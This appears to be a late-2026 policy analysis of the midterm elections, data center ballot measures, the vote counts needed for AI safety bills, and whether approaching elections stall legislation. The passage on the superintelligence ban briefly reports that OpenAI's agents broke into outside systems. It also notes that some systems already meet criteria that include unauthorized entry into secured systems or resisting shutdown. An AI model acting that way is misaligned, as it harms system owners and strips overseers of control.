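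Reason argues that data centers mattered a great deal, mainly because voters connected them with electricity prices and so with the cost of living. But it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not, which complicates its argument. Reason attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Democrats may also have used the issue most in races that were already hard to win.

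Texas shows how hard it is to separate the causes. Governor Greg Abbott, who had welcomed data centers, ordered a pause on new ones a few months before the election. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who called the pause a sham. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but doubted that Abbott would have won, given the size of his defeat.

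A swing against the president's party explains the national result better than AI does. Most voters told CBS News (2026) that Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision. Just over half also had an unfavorable view of the Democratic Party, so it is hard to read the result as an endorsement of any Democratic program, including on AI. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, called attempts to declare an AI election or a data center election "wish-casting". The polls mostly support his view, though his group generally favors the industry's position.

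### The data center ballot measures

Voters in ten states also decided local ballot measures on data centers. Nazzaro and Frazin counted 41 measures, and voters sided against data centers on all but one. Other totals go up to 46, partly because trackers disagree about what to include. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites one tracker that counted 33 measures to restrict data centers and 13 to permit them. All 33 restrictions were on course to pass, and 11 of the 13 permissive measures were on course to fail.

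The data center ballot measures varied widely. Urbana and Hubbard, in Ohio, banned data centers outright with 76% and 77% of the vote. A measure in Kansas imposed a ten-year ban on those that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). Voters rejected only the measure in Harwood, North Dakota, which would have required public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the measures opposed data center development, and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures.

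These were not a random sample of American towns. Ohio alone held 21 of the votes, and a place where residents collect signatures against a data center probably has more opponents than most. But NBC's exit poll found that 76% of voters nationwide would oppose a data center in their own community, so the local results seem to reflect national opinion on data centers themselves.

Votes against data centers are weak evidence of support for AI safety legislation. A resident of Urbana can vote to keep out a data center because of noise, water or electricity bills and have no opinion on whether OpenAI needs an outside auditor. Some of the opposition reflects a broader distrust of AI, since voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to oppose local data centers. That distrust could help a safety bill, or it could lead only to another bill on electricity rates.

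Hashim (2026) drew the same distinction in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, the morning after the election. He concluded that AI had decided some local races and ballot measures but did not seem to have decided how people voted in general.

The election sent more supporters of AI safety legislation to Washington. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat, as did Manny Rutinel, who had promoted AI regulation in Colorado's legislature and made it central to his campaign. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned in his victory speech that AI "risks human extinction". Voters may have chosen these candidates for other reasons, but the winners will still vote on AI bills.

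### The votes Democrats still need

If every member votes and every Democrat agrees, the December 1 count gives these margins:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 of 435 | 259 | 41 to spare |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 56 | 4 short |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 of 435 | 259 | 31 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 of 100 | 56 | 11 short |

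Democrats could therefore pass a safety bill in the House without Republican votes, even if 41 of their own members voted no. Democratic votes alone would fall 31 short of overriding a veto there, or 28 short if the party also won all three unsettled seats.

Getting enough votes is harder in the Senate. Only four Republicans are needed, and at least that many have said they want some kind of AI law. But Josh Hawley wants federal testing, John Kennedy wants a kill switch that the developer controls, and Ted Cruz wants limits on state laws. Each Democrat who opposes the resulting compromise as too weak or too strict also adds one to the number of Republicans needed.

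Congress seems unable to override a veto for now, because doing so would take the votes of a quarter of Senate Republicans and almost a fifth of House Republicans. Absences would slightly lower the number of votes needed for an override, but not the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

Hashim nevertheless expected a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act to pass in the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He argued that Democrats would have less need to compromise, that a heavy defeat would free Republicans to defy Trump, and that members of Congress would fear industry super PACs less. He also thought Trump might sign it, because AI companies were softening their opposition and the president might replace the advisers he blamed for the defeat.

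The first part of this forecast is more convincing than the second. Democrats control the House agenda and need only four Republican senators, so a bill could well reach Trump. But Trump has consistently opposed binding rules, and government approval of models goes well beyond the voluntary audits he endorsed in September. The Cato Institute expected a White House committed to self-regulation to resist calls for broad regulation, and thought action would shift to the states.

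The dispute over state laws is another reason for doubt. Blair Levin of New York University, a former Democratic official, told Broadband Breakfast in October that Democrats would refuse a bill that broadly overrode state laws and that Trump was unlikely to sign one that left them in place. The election has made the Democrats' refusal firmer but has not changed Trump's position. Representative Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act, which would let states keep stricter rules, makes this conflict more likely.

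Democrats could avoid a veto by attaching safety rules to a defense or spending bill that Trump would find hard to reject, but the bill would still need 60 Senate votes. A budget reconciliation bill can't be filibustered, but Trump could veto it. The Byrd Rule would also probably allow such a bill to tax data centers, as Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees are considering, but not to require safety audits.

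### What the majority can do alone

Control of a chamber gives Democrats powers that require neither Republican votes nor the president's signature. They will chair the committees, schedule hearings, issue subpoenas and set the legislative agenda, as the National Law Review explains. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker in January, can bring a safety bill to the House floor, which Speaker Mike Johnson would not do.

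Subpoenas may have the quickest effect on AI companies. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them; New York's law allows 72. They could only ask while in the minority, but from January they can subpoena incident records and order executives to testify under oath. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked that Democrats would "need to plant new forests for all of the subpoenas", and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, promised before the election to bring AI executives before Congress.

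A committee can subpoena auditors' findings and release them, which could fill one gap in the September accord, since the accord did not require companies to publish them. The committee cannot tell a company how to test a model or block a release, and a company can fight a subpoena in court for months. Investigations will also compete for time, since Democrats' lists include Nvidia's chip sales, data centers, surveillance and Elon Musk.

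Hearings could still help a bill later. Several senators said in September that they did not yet understand the technology well enough to regulate it, and testimony about real incidents would weaken that excuse.

### The lame-duck session

Republicans control both chambers until January 3. In October, some Democrats feared that Republicans would use the weeks after the election to force through their own AI bill, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The possible bills were the draft by John Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, and the original FRONTIER Act. Neither seems to have advanced. On December 4, AP described several bills and drafts circulating in the Capitol but did not report a vote on any.

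The defeat gave Democrats even less reason to accept such a deal. Senate Republicans would have needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster in December, and those Democrats could expect better terms a few weeks later.

The Senate did act on AI's energy costs. On November 9, it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits, according to Crowell & Moring. Among other things, the bill would direct federal energy regulators to protect households from the costs of supplying data centers. Senators still had to consider amendments before a final vote.

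Limits on chip exports had the best chance of becoming law. Lawmakers from both parties wanted to add them to the annual defense bill. On November 19, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped by then.

Lau and colleagues reported on December 1 that lawmakers were circulating revised language from four bills. One of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would now permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding chip limits to the final bill.

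Such limits put no safety duties on American developers, so they are not AI safety legislation in the sense of SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. But officials often oppose safety rules because China might catch up, and that argument would be weaker if the limits left Chinese companies with less access to advanced chips.

### Democratic plans for 2027

In an Associated Press story that WFTV republished in November, Chuck Schumer's spokeswoman said that Senate Democrats were working on "comprehensive legislation" and would make AI a top priority. The Democrats had not yet agreed on its contents. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes one party insider as saying, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Irwin and colleagues expected some Democrats to start with disclosure rules that California and New York already have, others to push for independent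 audits, and progressives to seek moratoriums.

The plans that incoming or returning members have announced range from testing standards to criminal penalties:

| Sponsor | Proposal | Main idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maria Cantwell | Six-principle framework | Enforceable standards, independent audits before release, mandatory incident reports |
| Mark Warner | SAFE AI Act | Federal testing of models and a ban on software that bypasses safety controls |
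| Ted Lieu | AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability, with federal power to order a shutdown |
| Ro Khanna | Human Control Over AI Act | No models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence, and a pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists |

Cantwell's plan may matter most, because she is in line to replace Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee and would then decide which AI bills it takes up. Under her plan, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the standards. Developers would have to report loss of control over AI agents, dangerous cyber capabilities, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe self-improvement. Audits would take place before a model's release, which is stricter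 than the FRONTIER Act's yearly audits. In September she objected to overriding state laws in exchange for weak federal standards, so she might be more willing to negotiate over overriding them if the federal standards were stronger.

Sanders and Casar introduced their ban in September, and in the first week of December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should be considered a national emergency. Their bill defines superintelligence partly by whether a system can speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorization and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Some systems already do at least one of these things. OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in 2026, and the evaluator METR estimated in November that AI was driving most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic. If a system has to meet only one of the criteria rather than all of them, the ban could cover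 models that companies use today.

The permanent ban is unlikely to attract four Republican senators, but it makes an audit requirement look moderate. Members who vote for audits can tell worried constituents that they chose the workable option. The ban could also make it easier for Trump to describe all Democratic proposals as attempts to stop AI.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the legislation. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, which a chamber creates for a particular subject, to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who challenged Schumer for the leadership, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see details first, and Sanders did not endorse the idea. Cruz said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense". On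 December 1, Democrats re-elected Schumer as leader. He had not stated a position on the issue.

The House has the same dispute. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel, but by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. Chairs who have already drafted AI bills have an interest in keeping control of the issue. A new committee would need members, staff and rules before it could start work, so creating one could use up the months when Democrats have the most momentum. But leaving AI with several committees could lead to incompatible bills, which is roughly what happened in the Senate in September.

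In November, Democrats George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. It had more than two dozen members by the end of the month. A caucus is an informal group that cannot send a bill to the floor, but this one plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised.

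### Whether Republicans will change course

In October, Republican technology consultant Evan Swarztrauber told Broadband Breakfast that if Democrats won only a narrow House majority, Republicans could claim that their light-touch approach to AI had been right, since the president's party usually loses seats in a midterm. He thought Democratic gains large enough to flip the Senate could instead push Republicans toward tougher measures, such as Hawley's bill on AI liability or the FRONTIER Act.

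On the same panel, Levin predicted more specifically that if Democrat Sherrod Brown won in Ohio and Abbott lost in Texas, politicians would conclude that "the revolt against AI and data centers is real". Brown won and Abbott lost. The effect on legislation depends more on whether members of Congress believe that conclusion than on whether it is accurate.

Some Republicans outside Congress seem to think the party's position on AI hurt it in the election. Miller and colleagues quote Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, who said the message "beat China" had not resonated where the party most needed it to. In *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, McHugh, Sutton and colleagues quote the conservative Daniel Cochrane, who said voters had rejected an alliance of "Big AI and Big Government". Swarztrauber now said that the party's association with "runaway AI" had not helped, though he thought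 voters cared more about the Iran war and its effects at home.

There is much less evidence of a change among Republican legislators. Moran's role in the new caucus shows he is still interested, but he had already introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Lieu in July. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had already endorsed a kill switch in early October. Jay Obernolte, Trahan's Republican partner on the FRONTIER Act, had not accepted her stricter version by the end of November. Johnson's support for chip limits fits the party's existing hostility to China, and such limits do not require companies to do anything about the safety of their models.

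The defeat may even have made the remaining Republicans less willing to compromise. A party that loses so many seats usually loses them in the most competitive places, so those who survive tend to represent safer Republican areas and have more to fear from a Trump-backed primary challenger. Levin thinks passing regulation is also risky for Democrats, because he expects AI stocks to fall sharply at some point and voters may then blame the party for the losses, whatever the cause.

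Cruz gave the most encouraging sign for a bipartisan bill. He said in November that the parties were already talking about the next Congress, and he hoped they would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". The election may not have prompted this, because he was already working on a bill with Klobuchar in September. He also complained then about the "patchwork of state laws" and wanted judges to have a role. If he keeps those conditions, Democrats will have to win his vote with a concession on state law that their larger majority was supposed to let them avoid.

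## Does an approaching election stall legislation? The cases compared

Elections do not generally stop Congress from legislating. The Washington Post's *Believe it or not, Congress gets more done in election years* (2014) reports that in every two-year Congress since 1947, members had passed more bills in the second year, an election year, than in the first. An approaching election affects which bills get a vote more than how many pass. In the AI cases, the position of the president or governor predicts the outcome better than how close the next election is.

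### Why legislators act when they do

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that most of what members do makes sense if their main goal is re-election. They advertise themselves, claim credit for benefits to their voters, and take positions. Members can take a position without passing a bill, so even Warner's blocked request in September 2026 could help him win re-election.

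John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy. He concluded that a major change becomes possible during a "policy window," when people recognize a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood and the people in office favor it. These windows close quickly, so a proposal that still needs drafting often comes too late.

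Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines how policymakers responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Such "focusing events" can create opportunities to pass legislation. They are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public learns of them at the same time as officials. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for more than a decade when the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, less than three months before a midterm election.

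In these terms, the window was half open in September 2026. Many senators recognized a problem, but they had not agreed on a text and the president was hostile. The hacking by OpenAI's agents was also a weak focusing event, because it left no visible damage comparable to miles of oiled coastline.

### When in a two-year Congress laws pass

Members of Congress passed nearly twice as many bills in election years as in other years, according to The Washington Post's figures, although they introduced only about half as many and had less time. The House sat for an average of 139 days in midterm years and 156 in years without an election. More bills pass in election years partly because bills introduced in the first year of a Congress are ready by the second and expire at the end of it. In these figures, a bill to rename a post office also counts the same as a health care overhaul.

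Congress passes many of its laws after the election. Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck* found that 151 of the 344 laws of the 2019–2020 Congress, or 44%, passed in its last two months. Before the 2000s, lame-duck sessions were less common and typically produced about a fifth of a Congress's laws. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) counted 106 laws enacted by the 2023–2024 Congress as of October 23, 2024, and WRTV's *Congress wrapped* put the final total at 274, so more than 60% came after that date. The current Congress had enacted 101 by late June 2026, by Legis1's count.

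These totals are weak evidence about controversial bills. The Mercatus Center points out that large and disputed bills take longest to prepare, so they would tend to come up late in the year anyway. Lindstädt and Vander Wielen's *Dynamic Partisanship*, which analyzed 20,450 House votes from 1955 to 2004, offers better evidence. It found that as an election approached, party leaders scheduled fewer votes that divided the parties, and members were less likely to side with their own party on the divisive votes that remained. Democratic leaders similarly postponed a vote on extending George W. Bush's tax cuts until after the 2010 midterms.

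That pattern may have weakened since. In *When Republicans stopped moderating to win*, the political science blogger smotus describes newer research by Mike Cowburn and Sean Theriault, who found that Republican senators no longer move toward the center in election years and may even move right to avoid primary challenges. *Congressional Approval and Party Brands in the U.S. Congress* reports that the majority party's electoral standing affects how bipartisan its bills are, but finds no sign that this effect changes as an election approaches.

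Other democracies also pass more laws before elections. *Conditional political legislation cycles* (Padovano and Sy, 2026) studied 20 countries and found that the number of laws rises significantly about six months before a legislature's term ends. The rise is larger in presidential systems, especially under divided government.

Padovano (2025) describes a theory in which legislators pass laws that satisfy lobbies early in a term and voters late in it. Congress's record on AI fits this theory well. In the first six months of the current Congress, Republicans tried to ban state AI laws, and the ban was a top priority of large technology companies. Seven weeks before the election, the House voted almost unanimously to protect households from the energy costs of data centers. However, two bills are not much of a test, and the ban was part of a budget bill whose schedule had nothing to do with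 AI.

### Five ways an election can matter

People who say that an election "stalled" a bill may mean several different things, and one of the possible effects speeds bills up:

- Less floor time. Members go home to campaign, which hurts bills that need long debate more than short or popular ones.
- Denying the other party a success. A party blocks a bill it could live with because its opponents would get the credit. In early 2024, Senate Republicans abandoned a border bill that one of them had negotiated, after Trump came out against it.
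- Waiting for a better majority. A party that expects to gain seats holds out for better terms. The Congressional Research Service (2009) found that some lame-duck sessions, including those of 1944, 1982 and 2004, left major matters to the next Congress, especially when the same party was about to have a larger majority.
- Fear of donors or voters. Members avoid a recorded vote that could cost them money or support.
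- Pressure to be seen to act. Members want something to show voters, which can be a law but can also be a speech or a symbolic measure.

Voters don't reliably reward Congress for passing major laws. Roll Call's *Voters Reward a Do-Something Congress. Wrong, Recent Results Show* (2018) describes how Democrats passed historic health care and financial laws in 2010 and then lost 62 House seats. But legislators may still respond to pressure to pass laws, since they can't know in advance what voters will reward.

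### Laws that passed near a midterm

President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on July 30, 2002, 14 weeks before the midterm elections. Roll Call describes that year's new rules for public companies as the biggest increase in such regulation since the Depression. The energy company Enron had collapsed the previous December, and in late June the telephone company WorldCom admitted hiding $3.8 billion in costs. A month later the Senate passed the final bill 99 to 0 and the House passed it 423 to 3.

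Congress could move that fast because the House had already passed a milder bill in April, and a Senate committee had approved a stricter one a week before WorldCom's announcement. Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, but neither party wanted to defend corporate accountants in an election year. Bush had preferred a lighter law but signed this one, which shows that public pressure can change a president's position.

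President Joe Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act on August 9, 2022, 13 weeks before a midterm, but it was an easier bill to pass than AI safety legislation. It provided about $52.7 billion to support American chip production and research, so a few companies gained a great deal and taxpayers shared the cost. AI safety legislation imposes costs on a few companies and spreads the benefits across the public.

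Even so, party rivalry nearly stopped the chips bill. On June 30, Senate Republican leader Mitch McConnell threatened to block it as long as Democrats pursued a separate party-line bill. He relented when that bill seemed dead, and the Senate passed the chips bill 64 to 33 on July 27. Hours later, Democratic negotiators announced that they had revived the party-line bill.

The Homeland Security Act is the clearest case of an election delaying a law. Bush wanted the new department, but he and Senate Democrats spent the autumn of 2002 fighting over job protections for its employees. Republicans then won the midterms, which left Democrats little reason to keep resisting. The Senate passed a bill on November 19, and Bush signed the final version on November 25, according to the Congressional Research Service. The election ended the dispute by strengthening the president's party, whereas the 2026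 election strengthened the opposition.

Other major laws have also passed close to an election. Michigan Public (2022) cites Reagan's tax overhaul of October 1986, and Roll Call's *Notable Bills of the ’00s* (2009) dates the bank rescue to October 3, 2008, a month before a presidential election.

The AI bills of 2026 lacked several advantages these laws had. No investors had lost their savings, and no industry stood to collect billions. Congress also started late. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act 15 weeks before the midterms, about the time of year when Bush and Biden signed their laws. Above all, Bush and Biden were willing to sign, while Trump opposed binding rules.

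However, a bill can fail even when the president is willing to sign it. In July 2024, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3 and Biden was ready to sign it, but Speaker Mike Johnson never brought it to a vote in the House. Sarbanes-Oxley, the CHIPS Act and the Homeland Security Act are useful examples because they passed, but for the same reason they can't show how often similar bills fail.

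### What an outgoing majority does

A party that loses its majority in an election has a last chance to use it before the new Congress begins. Yuravlivker's *The Lame Duck Congress* (2013) uses data from 1877 to 1995 to argue that elections that change party control give the outgoing party a reason to pass more significant laws before it leaves. *Institutional Context and Party Power* (2011) found that House leaders successfully pursued more partisan agendas in the lame-duck sessions of 1877 to 1933. In modern lame-duck sessions, leaders usually prefer to deal only with must-pass bills, but Roll Call's *Lame Duck Sessions Don’t Hatch Procedural Quackery* (2014) makes an exception for elections that take Congress away from the president's party, as in 2006 and 2010.

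Congress passed two safety laws between an election and the start of the new Congress. The Congressional Research Service lists the 1980 "superfund" law on chemical contamination, which followed large Republican gains, and the 2010 food safety law, which followed the Democrats' loss of the House. In both cases the party losing power wanted the law and had a president who would sign it.

In December 2026 the outgoing majority is Republican, so the same incentive favors overriding state AI laws more than regulating AI companies. Republicans would still need Democratic votes in the Senate to override those laws. Trump was in a similar position in December 2018, after his party had lost the House, and he signed the First Step Act, a bipartisan reform of prisons and sentencing that he supported.

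### The AI cases

The table lists the cases closest to an election first. It includes Florida's bill, which mostly concerned chatbots, and two attempts to ban state AI laws, because these cases help separate the possible causes. "Months" means months to the next general election.

| Case | Months | Party in control | President's or governor's position | Procedure | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
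| California SB 1047, September 2024 | 1 | Democrats | Newsom opposed it | Ordinary bill | Newsom vetoed it |
| Warner's AI Safety Board bill, September 2026 | 1 | Republicans | Trump opposed binding rules | Unanimous consent | Cruz blocked it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 1 | Republicans | Trump sought it | Voluntary pledge | Trump and six executives signed it |
| Kennedy's kill switch bill, September 2026 | 1½ | Republicans | Trump opposed binding rules | Unanimous consent | Paul blocked it |
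| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, September 2026 | 1–2 | Republicans | Trump opposed binding rules | Private talks; a request to leaders | No vote |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | 2 | Democrats | Newsom accepted voluntary audits | Ordinary bills | Newsom signed them |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 3 | Republicans | Trump opposed binding rules | House committees | No committee vote |
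| Florida's AI Bill of Rights, April 2026 | 6 | Republicans | DeSantis wanted it; the White House did not | Special session | The House filed no bill |
| Utah HB 286, early 2026 | 8 | Republicans | Cox defended state action; the White House opposed the bill | Ordinary bill | The House set it aside |
| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | 10 | Democrats | Hochul wanted a lighter law | Ordinary bill, then negotiated changes | Hochul signed it on condition of changes |
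| Ban on state AI laws, December 2025 | 11 | Republicans | Trump supported it | Defense bill, 60 Senate votes | Leaders dropped it |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | 13 | Democrats | Newsom supported it | Ordinary bill | Newsom signed it |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | 16 | Republicans | Trump did not publicly back the final compromise | Budget bill, simple majority | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
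| Any AI safety bill in the lame-duck session, by early December 2026 | 23 | Republicans until January | Trump opposed binding rules | Ordinary or must-pass bill | No reported vote |

Measures succeeded and failed at both ends of the table. The position of the president or governor separates the successes from the failures better. No measure in the table became law when the person who had to sign it, or the leader of that person's party, opposed it. Support did not guarantee success, as Florida's bill and the ban in the defense bill show.

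The FRONTIER Act best fits the explanation that legislators were waiting for a better majority, and partly fits the explanation that they were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the midterms. Even without these motives, Johnson would probably have kept the bill off the floor.

Lack of floor time mattered most in September, when the House left and no Senate bill could become law before the election. Kennedy's and Warner's requests fit both that shortage and the pressure to be seen to act. Trump's accord also fits that pressure, since it gave him something to announce without a law. The vote on data center costs closely fits Lindstädt and Vander Wielen's findings, since leaders chose a bill that nearly everyone could support.

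Fear of donors has the least direct evidence, because a bill that nobody dared to sponsor would not appear in the table. Fear of voters is easier to see. In July 2025, Cruz said that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the ban. The midterms were still 16 months away, so the election's timing had little to do with their reluctance.

Election timing also explains little in the states. Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 and signed others in 2026, all within two months of an election, while Utah's HB 286 stalled eight months before one.

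### Timing or the president?

The state cases favor the second explanation, though imperfectly, because a governor's support depends partly on what a bill requires. Newsom and Hochul supported later versions partly because legislators had weakened them. Counting only signatures would leave out the duties that legislators removed to win the governors' support.

The federal cases are weaker evidence on whether an approaching election stalls legislation. Every federal safety bill in the table before November came up within about three months of an election and under a president who opposed binding rules, so these cases can't show which did more to stop the bills. Johnson's reluctance could have come from Trump's position, the campaign, his own beliefs about China, or all three. The laws of 2002 and 2022 show only that Congress can pass a major law with a midterm three months away.

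Congress still has not acted on AI safety in the lame-duck session, even though the next federal election is almost two years away. This is weak evidence that an approaching election is not the only cause of the delay, because Democrats now have a new reason to wait until they take over in January.

The party out of the White House may have underestimated a drawback of waiting for the midterms. Its victory brings divided government, with one party in the White House and the other in control of Congress. Hughes and Carlson (2015), in *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, studied more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010 and found that divided government adds about 60 days to the time a bill takes to become law. The delay appears only when the parties are at least moderately far apart, as they are now. *Divided government and the legislative productivity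 of congress, 1945-94*, which covers 17,663 laws, estimates that divided government reduces the number of landmark laws by about 30%.

Those averages don't settle whether an AI bill will pass. Curry and Lee, in *Nonparty Government*, examined the votes on every law from 1973 to 2016 and found that most, including landmark laws, had substantial support from both parties. A safety bill in the spring of 2027 would be the first case with the same president in office and the next election more than 18 months away. It still wouldn't isolate the effect of election timing, because the majority in Congress will have changed too.
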